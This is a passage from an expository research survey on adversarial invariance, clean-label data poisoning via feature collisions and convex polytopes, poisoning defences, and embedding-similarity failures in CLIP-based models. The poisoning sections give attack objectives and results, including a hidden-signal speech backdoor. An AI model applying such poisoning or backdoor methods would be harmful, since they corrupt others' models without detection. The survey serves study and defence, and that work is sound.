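Tramèr and colleagues generalise this argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that makes people label it differently, and suppose that some images with the same label as x are further from x than ε*(x). If the radius is below ε*(x), the training goal does not cover those images. If it is above ε*(x), the network has to give x's label to an image that people label differently. To avoid both problems, the distance measure would have to place every image with the same label closer to x than every image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification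 task, because anyone with the measure and one example of each category could label any image correctly by finding the nearest example.

This limit applies to training with a fixed radius, not to what a network can do, since the network with its boundary at 1 makes neither kind of mistake.

A dataset may also contain features that are too robust. In a toy task from Tramèr and colleagues, the sign of one number, either −½ or ½, determines the true label. A second number, either −1 or 1, nearly always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up dataset. A network that uses only the second number gives the same output under any change of up to 0.99, even though changing the first number by just over 0.5 changes the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and small changes to the image hardly affect it.

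*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. If a network first turns every pixel black or white, changes of less than half the brightness range rarely affect it. But a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 can disappear in that first step, so both digits become the same image before the network classifies them.

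Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with a large radius still did worse than an undefended network. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on altered digits, using labels from ten people. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of test image.

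| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary adversarial examples | Digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial plus altered digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once gave the best compromise, but the resulting network still recognised fewer altered digits than the standard one. Adding altered digits after standard training did not help either (77.9 per cent).

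The radii in these experiments are much larger than those typically used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had length 19, more than six times the common training limit of 3, so adversarial training at that limit doesn't force a network to ignore it.

In small images, even slight changes can alter what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-10 images that a standard set of attacks had changed by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. From a small test with people, they estimated that about 10 per cent of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Their best network scored 74 per cent, so most of its errors were still real mistakes. But because the benchmark counts only the original label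 as correct, a network that scored well above 90 per cent would have to disagree with people about some of the altered images.

### Walking from one photograph to another

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary networks using photographs in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. Their method is called Level Set Traversal, where a level set is the set of inputs to which the network gives the same confidence for a category. The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and gradually changes it towards a target image, such as a dog, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high.

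At each step, the method calculates the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient g, the direction in which the network's error for "goose" rises fastest. It removes the part of Δ that lies along g and moves a small way along the rest:

step = η ( Δ − g (g·Δ) / ‖g‖² ).

If Δ = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2), for instance, the image moves along (3, 0). The confidence does not change for very small moves at right angles to g, but it can drift over longer ones. The method therefore adds a tiny step against the gradient to raise the confidence. It stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. In the main experiments, η was 0.01 and the walk took up to 400 steps.

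Holding the confidence in one category constant, like holding any single unit's response constant, rules out only one direction of movement, and the direct route to the target lies mostly along the other directions. The measurements suggest that this constraint slowed the walk very little. A walk that covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance at every step would reduce that distance by a factor of about 20 between steps 100 and 400, and the actual factor for a standard ResNet-50 was about 18.

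Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets for each. In the table, the distance is how much a pixel value in the final image typically differs from the same value in the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns give the network's average confidence in the source category.

| Network and training | Distance from target | At the source | On the straight path | In the triangle |
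|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S transformer, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S transformer, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by about two brightness steps out of 256 per pixel value. They looked like the target dog, but the network still labelled them "goose". An ordinary attack on the dog photograph could produce a similar image. The new finding is that a path of images, all of which the network confidently labels "goose", connects it to a photograph of a real goose.

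The walk can curve, but the network's confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image. These lines form a star around each source, with one arm towards each target. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a source may have as many arms as there are images in the other categories, though they tested only five per source. Confidence collapses even slightly beyond the final image. The confidence figures are averages over sampled points, so they could miss short dips between those points.

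For images from ordinary attacks, however, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the median confidence fell almost to zero along a straight line from the attacked image to a real photograph of the category that the network assigned to it. Gupta and colleagues had similar results when they blended their dotted pictures into photographs. Neither finding proves that the inputs lie in separate regions, because a curved path might still connect them. Level Set Traversal makes its final image by changing the source image step by step, so some connection is guaranteed. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the straight connections partly to averaging the confidence-raising steps over many iterations.

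The last column covers the triangle between a source and two of its final images. Confidence there was much higher for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one, which Balasubramanian and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive far beyond the changes it was trained on. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because the adversarially trained network's final images were further from their targets. Stopping the standard network's walks early raised its confidence in the triangle to 0.70 at a distance of 0.052. This is still well below the adversarially trained network's 0.83, so the difference in distance explains only part of the gap. For the transformer, average confidence was lower with adversarial training than without it.

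### Large changes that leave nothing to recognise

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, required only that the change to the image be large. The search method keeps the network's label correct and moves the image farther from the original whenever it comes within a chosen distance. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence at every distance tested.

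Five people labelled some of these images. They recognised 88 per cent at a distance of 2.5, 37 per cent at 8 and about 8 per cent at 16, where they usually answered that they could not tell. Random noise of the same size reduced recognition just as much, to 5 per cent, so people's failure is unsurprising. It is more interesting that the network's answer did not change. These images would not meet the criterion of Tramèr and colleagues, who required people to see a different category. They are closer to unrecognisable metamers that start from a photograph instead of noise.

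Borji's success rate stayed at 100 per cent with adversarial training. Other networks often gave the images a different label, especially for larger photographs. VGG-16 gave the expected label to only 10 per cent of the ImageNet pictures made for a ResNet-152, and to none after larger changes. Most of the invariances the search exploited were evidently specific to one network.

### How adversarial training can help and harm

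Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but it also made networks more likely to miss a changed digit. These results are compatible because a network's late-stage representation can change while its final label stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that a stage copies the input and the classifier after it puts the boundary at 1.4. Every metamer of that stage is identical to the original input, yet the network mislabels everything between 1 and 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction. A large radius forces the network's decisions to be too invariant but implies nothing about its earlier layers, so their result is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust networks have better representations.

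Borji's images show such a difference between label and representation. Those made for a ResNet-18 had normal-looking labels and confidence, but a detector flagged all of them by measuring how far their penultimate-layer activations were from those of ordinary photographs. When Borji's search also kept the activations close to normal, the detector flagged none of the images, and nearly all of them kept their labels.

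Vision-language models can also fail to use visual evidence that their image encoders capture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six pictures for which three models gave the same kind of wrong answer, such as saying that a visible object was absent, with confidence above 0.99. Removing the relevant part of the picture hardly affected the answers, although the evidence was detectable in the encoder's output. These cases were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is.

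The size of the changes also matters. Tramèr and colleagues' networks had to withstand changes of 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range in every pixel, while the robust networks in the Level Set Traversal experiments were trained with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. Training with that smaller limit can remove a network's sensitivity to faint noise without making it ignore most changes of category.

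Level Set Traversal also gives some sign of both effects in the same ResNet-50. After adversarial training, the walks ended further from their targets, sometimes with visible traces of the source, which fits the metamer results. Yet the network was also more confident across the triangles between the images. Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how far their altered digits moved the late-stage activations. That measurement would directly test whether the robust networks encoded the new digits internally without changing their output.

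## Poisoning training data with feature collisions

The collisions described so far tested networks that had finished training. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, instead added a colliding image to the training data and trained the network further. This can make the network misclassify a different image that nobody has altered. Most readers take the work as a warning about security, but it also shows what happens to a collision in the network's representations when the weights change.

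### How a correct label can teach a wrong answer

The attacker chooses a target, such as a test photograph of a fish, and a base image from the class they want the network to wrongly assign to the target, such as dogs. A search changes the base slightly until its representation nearly matches the target's. The resulting image, called a poison, still looks like a dog, so anyone labelling the training data will correctly label it a dog. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels or alter the target.

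If f(x) is the representation at the penultimate layer, the search minimises

‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖².

The first term is small when the network represents x and the target similarly, and the second is small when x looks like the base. β sets the balance between them. This optimisation is nearly the same as the search for a feature adversary, with the base as source and the target as guide, but it penalises large pixel changes instead of forbidding them.

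Each round of the search has two steps. The first moves the pixels in the direction that reduces the first term fastest. The second pulls every pixel part of the way back towards the base:

new pixel = (moved pixel + λβ × base pixel) / (1 + λβ),

where λ is the step size. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the base, the first step has raised it to 110, and λβ is 0.25. The new value is (110 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25 = 108, so the pull has undone a fifth of the change. If the pixel matters to the match, the next round pushes it away from 100 again. If it doesn't, it drifts back.

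If the match were exact and the earlier layers stayed fixed, any classifier that uses only f(x) would have to give the poison and the target the same label, although one shows a dog and the other a fish. It would get one of them wrong, as with the image pairs that became identical after resizing. Training would make it misclassify the target, because only the poison is in the training data, with the label "dog". When the match is only close, a classifier could in principle separate the two images, but nothing in the training favors doing so.

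For example, suppose the representations are two-dimensional, with dogs clustered around (−1, 0) and fish around (1, 0), and the classifier's boundary is the vertical line through the origin. The target is an unusual fish at (1, 2.1), and the poison, labelled "dog", is at (1, 2). The poison is on the fish side of the line, which counts as a training error. Tilting the line clockwise by a little more than 27 degrees corrects the error, but it also puts the target on the dog side. The ordinary dogs and fish stay on the same sides as before.

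### One poison is enough when only the last layer learns

In a common form of transfer learning, developers take a network that somebody else has trained and retrain only its last layer for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3, an image network with 2,048 activations at its penultimate layer, using 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target and a single poison image.

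The retrained network misclassified the target in every trial, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent. Its overall accuracy, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 per cent and never by more than 0.4. An earlier method, which estimated how much each training image influences the network's predictions, had succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on the same task. The poison and target matched closely compared with other matches in this report. The search aimed to bring the poison within 3 units of the target, the distance between the two most similar training images.

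The poisoned network's boundary differed from the clean network's by an average of 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the data. Some of this may come from the last layer's random starting weights, but the two-dimensional picture does predict a large rotation. Accuracy stayed high, probably because few other images lay in the part of the space that changed sides of the boundary.

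The perfect score also depended on the size of the task. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, including the poison. Fitting the images is then like solving 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns, so the classifier can fit every image, even a dog whose features lie among those of the fish. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100 per cent success is not generally possible. They achieved it again on 100 random targets after adding cats as a third class, but the extra class also raised the number of weights to 6,144, against 2,700 clean images. With far more images than weights, the classifier might be unable to fit the poison, and the target would keep its correct label.

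### Retraining every layer pulls the pair apart

The result changed when the earlier layers were trained too. Shafahi and colleagues took a small version of AlexNet, already trained on CIFAR-10, and retrained all its layers with one poisoned frog image whose representation overlapped that of a target airplane. Retraining moved the poison's representation back among the frogs, left the target's among the airplanes, and hardly changed the decision boundary.

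When a network's early layers are fixed, training can fit the poison's label only by moving the boundary. Training all the layers can instead stop the network from representing the frog as an airplane. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the search exploits imperfections in the early filters and that retraining corrects them. They compare this correction to adversarial training.

So a collision is specific to one set of weights, and further training can undo it. Full retraining also protected encoders from most of the pictures that Pulfer and colleagues had altered.

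To keep the pair together, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons made from different bases, and began by blending a faint copy of the target into each base:

γ × target + (1 − γ) × base.

With γ at 0.3, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53 per cent with random targets and 70 per cent when the targets were the 50 airplanes the network had classified with the least confidence. The boundary again rotated by only fractions of a degree, but this time the target's representation moved in among those of the base class.

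Shafahi and colleagues also tested the attack on one target with one component removed at a time. It failed without the blending, without the search for a matching representation, and when all the poisons were made from the same base image.

The blending makes these results harder to interpret as evidence about collisions, because a poison that is 30 per cent airplane resembles the target in a way people could also see. Shafahi and colleagues found the airplane hard to spot at that strength and noticeable at 50 per cent, though they admit that some of the poisoned frogs did not look clean. Retraining can remove an accidental match, but a network has more difficulty separating two pictures when one contains the other, so the matches that survived full retraining were partly due to real resemblance.

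### Surrounding the target instead of matching it

An attacker may not know the weights of the victim, the network that will learn from the poisons. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that two images with similar representations in one network may not have similar representations in another. An attacker can try to make the poison collide with the target in several known networks at once, but every activation in every network adds another condition, and meeting them all tends to make the target visible in the poison. When Zhu and colleagues altered pictures of hooks to match a fish in several networks, a fish tail appeared in one picture and almost a whole fish in another.

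Zhu and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement. Instead of placing each poison on top of the target, they placed several around it, so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs:

f(target) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k),

where the weights c are never negative and add up to 1. The possible averages fill a shape with the poisons at its corners, called a convex polytope. If three poisons lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, a target at (1, 1) is inside their triangle, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. Any straight boundary that keeps all three poisons on one side keeps the target there too. A single poison at (1, 1.1) would be much closer to the target, but a boundary could still pass between them.

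Zhu and colleagues proved that the target is inside the polytope if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label also gives the target that label. The poisons no longer have to collide with the target, and the target can shift somewhat without leaving the polytope when the network changes.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make a network label a frog as a ship by including five poisoned ship images among the 500 used to retrain its last layer. They made the poisoned images using 18 networks of six designs, then tested them on newly trained networks of those designs and two others. The ordinary collision method did not succeed more than half the time on any design, while the polytope method succeeded about half the time or more on most.

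Fully retrained networks were again much harder to attack. Poisons that surrounded the target only at the last stage almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then made them surround it at several stages, reasoning that earlier stages separate the classes less cleanly, so the target is more likely to be grouped with the poisons. The success rate rose above 60 per cent on the designs used to make the poisons but remained very low on GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to those.

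The polytope search can stop once the target is just inside the shape, so a small shift in another network can put the target outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by giving each of the k poisons the same weight, 1/k, which puts the target at their average. This improved the success rate by an average of 7 per cent when only the last layer was trained and 27 per cent when all layers were. It was also 11 to 12 times faster, because the search no longer had to find the weights.

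They also surrounded several photographs of the same object at once, because a collision or polytope built around one photograph may not cover the object from another angle. The poisons then worked on 49.6 per cent of new photographs of that object, over 16 per cent more than when the search used one photograph.

### Poisoning without a collision

A poison can work without resembling the target in the network's representation. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) searches directly for training images that make a network mislabel the target. It simulates two steps of training on the poisoned data, measures how far the network has moved towards mislabelling the target, and adjusts the poisons to move it further. It does this with 24 networks at different points in their training and regularly restarts them from new random weights, so that the poisons do not depend on one network.

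Huang and colleagues found that their poisons did not overlap the target in the penultimate layer, or even lie among images of the target's class. Retraining on the poisoned data still moved the target across the decision boundary. On a task taken from Shafahi and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images, without blending a copy of the target into the poisons.

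The gap between MetaPoison and feature collision was greatest for networks trained from random starting weights. With 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision, tested on one pair of classes, never succeeded with any number of poisons. It creates its match using a trained network, but a victim trained from scratch learns different weights and has its own invariances.

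Researchers therefore have to establish a collision by measuring the representations, because a successful poisoning is not evidence of one. An attack may also fail despite an initial collision if training removes it.

### How much the results depend on the set-up

Researchers had tested these methods under such different conditions that their success rates were hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original experiments and then changed one thing at a time, with 100 trials for each change. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

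| Change to the original experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| More usual training, with cropped and flipped images | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 steps out of 255 | 7 | 80 |
| Early layers trained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 |
| Target flipped from left to right | 7 | 40 |

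The columns start from different experiments. The feature-collision test used 50 poisons and retrained every layer of a small AlexNet. The polytope test used five poisons and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 row doesn't change its setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues also give 19 instead of 12 for the polytope method in one place.

The 92 per cent is well above the 60 per cent that Shafahi and colleagues reported, even though all the layers were retrained in both cases. Blended poisons can evidently do better than the original experiment suggested, and the details of retraining matter a great deal. The result for small pixel changes matters more for the comparison with people. The original method penalises large changes but sets no firm limit, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a poisoned image of a cat that is no longer recognisable. Most of the success disappeared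 once they enforced a limit, so some of the original result depended on changes that people could see.

They also ran all the methods under the same conditions, with the 8-step limit. In the transfer test, 25 of the 2,500 images used to retrain the last layer were poisons. In the test that trained from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisons.

| Success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
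|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 |

Like MetaPoison, Witches' Brew works on the training process instead of creating a collision. It chooses poisons that change the weights at each training step much as training on the mislabelled target would.

The lowest scores are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. If a network misclassifies 6 per cent of test images and its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it puts about 0.7 per cent of all test images in any particular wrong class. By that standard, the first two methods had little or no effect on networks trained from scratch.

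Two other results show that some matches do carry over to new networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 trials with networks trained from scratch, compared with 32 per cent for Witches' Brew. The attacker had a trained network of the same design, and the new networks must have shared some of its response to the poisons. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, feature collision succeeded 69 per cent of the time on unknown networks when the attacker used several networks to make 250 poisons. But each class had only 250 training images, so every image in the base class must have been a poison.

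The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) calls feature-collision methods brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's design and training settings. It describes transfer learning as the natural setting for these methods, because many developers start from the same few public networks and an attacker can make poisons that collide with the target in all of them.

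Goldblum and colleagues also describe a protective use of the same idea. A tool called Fawkes alters a person's photographs so that a face recognition system cannot match them to unaltered ones. It worked with classifiers trained on small datasets, but researchers later found it ineffective against real systems.

### Finding poisons by their neighbours

A collision poison works because its representation in the network lies among images of a different class from its label, as when an image labeled "frog" lies among airplanes. This mismatch also makes the poison detectable. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses it to filter the training data. For every training image, the method finds the k images with the nearest representations at the penultimate layer. It removes the training image if its label is not the most common one among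 those k images.

The number k has to be large enough for images from the target's class to outnumber the poisons among the k nearest neighbors, because the poisons also lie near one another. A k more than twice the number of poisons is usually enough. The defender does not know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images per class.

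On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and removed 0.6 per cent of the clean images. It caught all 510 polytope poisons and removed 4.3 per cent of the clean images. A simpler filter, which removed the images furthest from the average of their class, caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons. Peri and colleagues used only sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence, so the poisons had probably reached the intended region of feature space.

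Adversarial training also helped. When the early layers were trained adversarially, 98.6 per cent of the polytope attacks failed, but accuracy fell from 94 to 85 per cent. The high failure rate fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that matches require larger changes in adversarially trained networks.

The filter works less well when the target's neighbourhood is less clear. Aghakhani and colleagues used it to stop their own attack, but only one in five of the images it removed was a poison. They add that poisons can get past the filter if they outnumber the images in the target's class, or if the target belongs to none of the training classes and so has no neighbours to outvote them. Huang and colleagues expect such filters to work less well on MetaPoison, whose poisons do not lie among the target's class.

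Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, filter training data using a few images that an expert has already checked. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, these were two clean images from each of the ten classes and two known poisons. A separate network, trained on other images, compares every training image with these 22. The method then scores each training image by averaging over the 22, counting poisons as 1 and clean images as 0, and giving more weight to more similar images. It removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

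Han and colleagues tested feature collision with three limits on the pixel changes, in 20 trials each and with 500 poisons per trial.

| Limit on pixel changes (steps out of 255) | 8 | 16 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no defence | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Success after the nearest-neighbour filter | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Success after SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisons found by the nearest-neighbour filter | 34 | 85 | 115 |
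| Poisons found by SAGE | 490 | 497 | 496 |

The nearest-neighbour filter found at most 23 per cent of the poisons here, compared with more than 99 per cent in the study by Peri and colleagues. One likely reason is that many of these poisons never reached the target. A poisoned frog that still lies among the other frogs in feature space has the same label as its neighbours, so the filter keeps it. The filter found more poisons when the search could change the pixels more, which supports this explanation. The poisons it missed may therefore have been mostly harmless, which would explain how it reduced the attack's success while leaving most of them in place.

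SAGE found nearly all of the poisons because it looks for images that resemble known poisons, not images that conflict with their labels. The attacker's changes evidently made the poisons resemble one another in a network the attacker had not used, even where they had not produced a collision in the network under attack. Both networks were built on ResNet-18, which may have helped. SAGE also removed about 270 to 510 clean images per trial, and accuracy fell by up to 2 percentage points. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who know about it, and suggest that such attackers could make the poisons less alike.

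People would find the poisons harder to spot. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack. They missed over 86 per cent of the correctly labelled poisons, which was close to chance.

By 2026, plain feature collision was one of the weaker attacks in such tests. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of the trials by Han and colleagues, and the method behind Witches' Brew in 75 to 100 per cent. Other attacks still use feature collision as a component. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, makes correctly labelled speech recordings collide with recordings that contain a hidden signal, so that the trained speech classifier later responds to the signal.

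## What collisions mean for similarity measured by embedding distance

The nearest-neighbour filter for poisons is one of many tools that use the distance between two representations to measure how alike the inputs are. Photo and document search engines return the items whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. Other tools explain a classifier's decision about an image by showing the training images whose representations are closest to it in the classifier. All of these can mislead if inputs with close embeddings look different to people.

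### Where the inference breaks

The reasoning for measuring similarity by embedding distance has two steps. First, if the embeddings of x and y are close, the later stages of the network will treat x and y in much the same way. Second, if the network treats them the same way, they must be alike in the respects that people care about.

In a collision, the first step still holds if the match is close enough. A feature adversary usually gets its guide's label because the network does treat the two pictures alike. The second step, inferring that people would also see them as alike, fails when people don't share the network's invariances.

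The three-input network from earlier, which adds its first two inputs and passes on the third, makes the same mistake. Suppose a search tool built on it stores two cases, (0, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 2.5), and receives the query (3, 1, 2). The network represents the query as (4, 2), the first case as (4, 2) and the second as (4, 2.5). The tool returns the first case, at distance 0, although it differs from the query by 3 in two of its numbers, while the second case differs by 0.5 in one. The first case is the right result for a user who cares only about the sum of the first two numbers, but not for one who cares about each of them, and the distance doesn't show which user the tool suits.

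A large distance between two embeddings also doesn't mean that the inputs are different. A search using a feature adversary would probably not find the photograph it was made from, although the two look the same.

### Predictions justified by their neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier on this inference and then attacked it. The method runs an image through a trained network and, at every layer, finds the 75 training images with the closest representations. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. The label's score is the share of several hundred labelled images, held out of training, that had at least that many neighbours with labels different from their own. For example, if 30 neighbours have a label other than "7", and 40 per cent of the held-out images had at least 30 mismatched neighbours,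 "7" gets a score of 0.4. The method predicts the label with the highest score and uses that score as the prediction's credibility.

The inference worked well on ordinary images. The method was about as accurate as the network alone on MNIST (99.1 against 99.2 per cent), and it was much less confident than the network about images unlike the training data. For pictures of letters instead of digits, the method's average credibility was 6 per cent, while the network's average confidence was 33 per cent. Papernot and McDaniel also found mislabelled test images by looking for predictions that had high credibility but contradicted the official label.

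The attack used Sabour and colleagues' search on the first layer, since a good match there should carry over to later layers. The guide was the image of a different digit whose first-layer representation was closest to that of the original image. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and on 70.0 per cent of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with changes of up to 0.1.

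Not all of these successes count against the inference. Papernot and McDaniel judged that the altered images they printed had become ambiguous or now showed the digit the method predicted. If a 3 has turned into a 5, its nearest neighbours should be 5s. No participants labelled the images, so it is unclear how many successes were real errors. The limit on changes to MNIST images was generous, since Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of that size could turn one digit into another for people.

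A better search caused far more errors with smaller changes. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the attacker only needs most of the neighbours to have the wrong label, whichever images they are. Once they are neighbours, their exact distance doesn't matter. The search therefore pulls the altered digit towards 75 training images of the wrong class at every layer, but gives little weight to moving it closer to images that are already near enough to count as neighbours. The table gives the results on MNIST with changes of up to 0.2.

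| Images | Accuracy | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Matched to one guide at the first layer | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Pulled towards many neighbours at every layer | 17.4% | 0.10 |

Credibility was low for the altered digits, as Papernot and McDaniel had intended, but also for some ordinary ones. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility could not be used to detect the attack without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered digits. When they limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, accuracy on the altered digits fell to 0.6 per cent and average credibility was 0.38. A few of their altered images may also look like different digits to people, such as 4s with closed tops that could pass for 9s.

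So a tool can return misleading neighbours even when the input doesn't closely match any one of them. Checking every layer makes this harder to cause but doesn't prevent it.

### Ordinary photographs with nearly the same embedding

Somebody altered all these digits on purpose, so they may not matter to a search engine for holiday photographs, which can be useful even if it fails on images that only an optimiser would produce. This argument is weak where outsiders can add files to a collection, because they can add altered ones. In many collections outsiders can't add files, and showing that collisions matter there requires evidence from unaltered images.

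In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for such images in two large photograph collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept pairs with a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They then built a benchmark called MMVP by writing 300 simple questions about the visible differences in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

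People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Models earned a point only if they were right about both images in a pair, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Of the vision-language models that Tong and colleagues tested in late 2023, all except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model can do worse than guessing if it gives the same answer for both images, because it then gets one right but earns no point.

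Two other collections came from similar searches. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) searched photograph sets such as COCO and, among the pairs that DINOv2 separated, kept the 200 closest in CLIP. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) took pairs with CLIP cosines between 0.96 and 0.99, from which the researchers picked by eye those that looked clearly different. The second method can find pairs that both encoders represent alike, which a search that relies on DINOv2 misses.

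These pairs only partly answer the objection. They are milder than metamers. Two photographs of dogs facing opposite ways look different, but people would still recognise a dog in both, which they would not in static. The researchers also kept only the failures. ImageNet has over a million photographs, which form hundreds of billions of possible pairs, so 150 chosen ones don't show how often a search engine returns a bad match.

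Conclusions about particular kinds of detail need even more caution. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns, such as orientation and counting, with 15 pairs each, and reported that larger CLIP-type models improved on only two. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (October 2026), which still used this test, warns that one pair moves a pattern's score by 6.67 points and that single scores should not be interpreted on their own. In the original results, one CLIP model got 8 of the 15 colour pairs right, and its higher-resolution version got only 3.

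### Close in one embedding, separate in another

CLIP's encoder can retain the difference between two images even when their CLIP embeddings nearly collide. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with three vision-language models that use the output of the same encoder, with its weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model got both parts right, for MMVP and for a set of photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another.

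| Model | MMVP | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7 | 95.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0 | 96.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On the left-or-right photographs, CLIP chose the correct caption 49 per cent of the time. It chose correctly for both images in only 1.9 per cent of pairs, so it nearly always gave both images the same caption. Either close image embeddings or close caption embeddings would produce this pattern.

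The other models do better partly because they use more of the encoder's output. CLIP compares an image with a caption through one summary embedding, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 embeddings, one for each image patch. Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that could use only the summary embedding. Its left-or-right score was 8.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for a similar version that used all the patch embeddings.

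A search engine that compares summary embeddings will treat the two inputs as nearly the same, whatever the patches contain. But the near-collision is weak evidence about what a larger system can distinguish, because it is not an exact match like those that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether closeness predicts errors on images not chosen for being confusable. For each of 36 coloured shapes, such as a red square, they averaged the embeddings of many pictures of it and subtracted the overall average. They showed three models pictures containing 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a particular shape was present. The more similar the target's embedding was to the closest embedding among the other shapes in the picture, the more often the models were wrong. When the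 target was present, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97.

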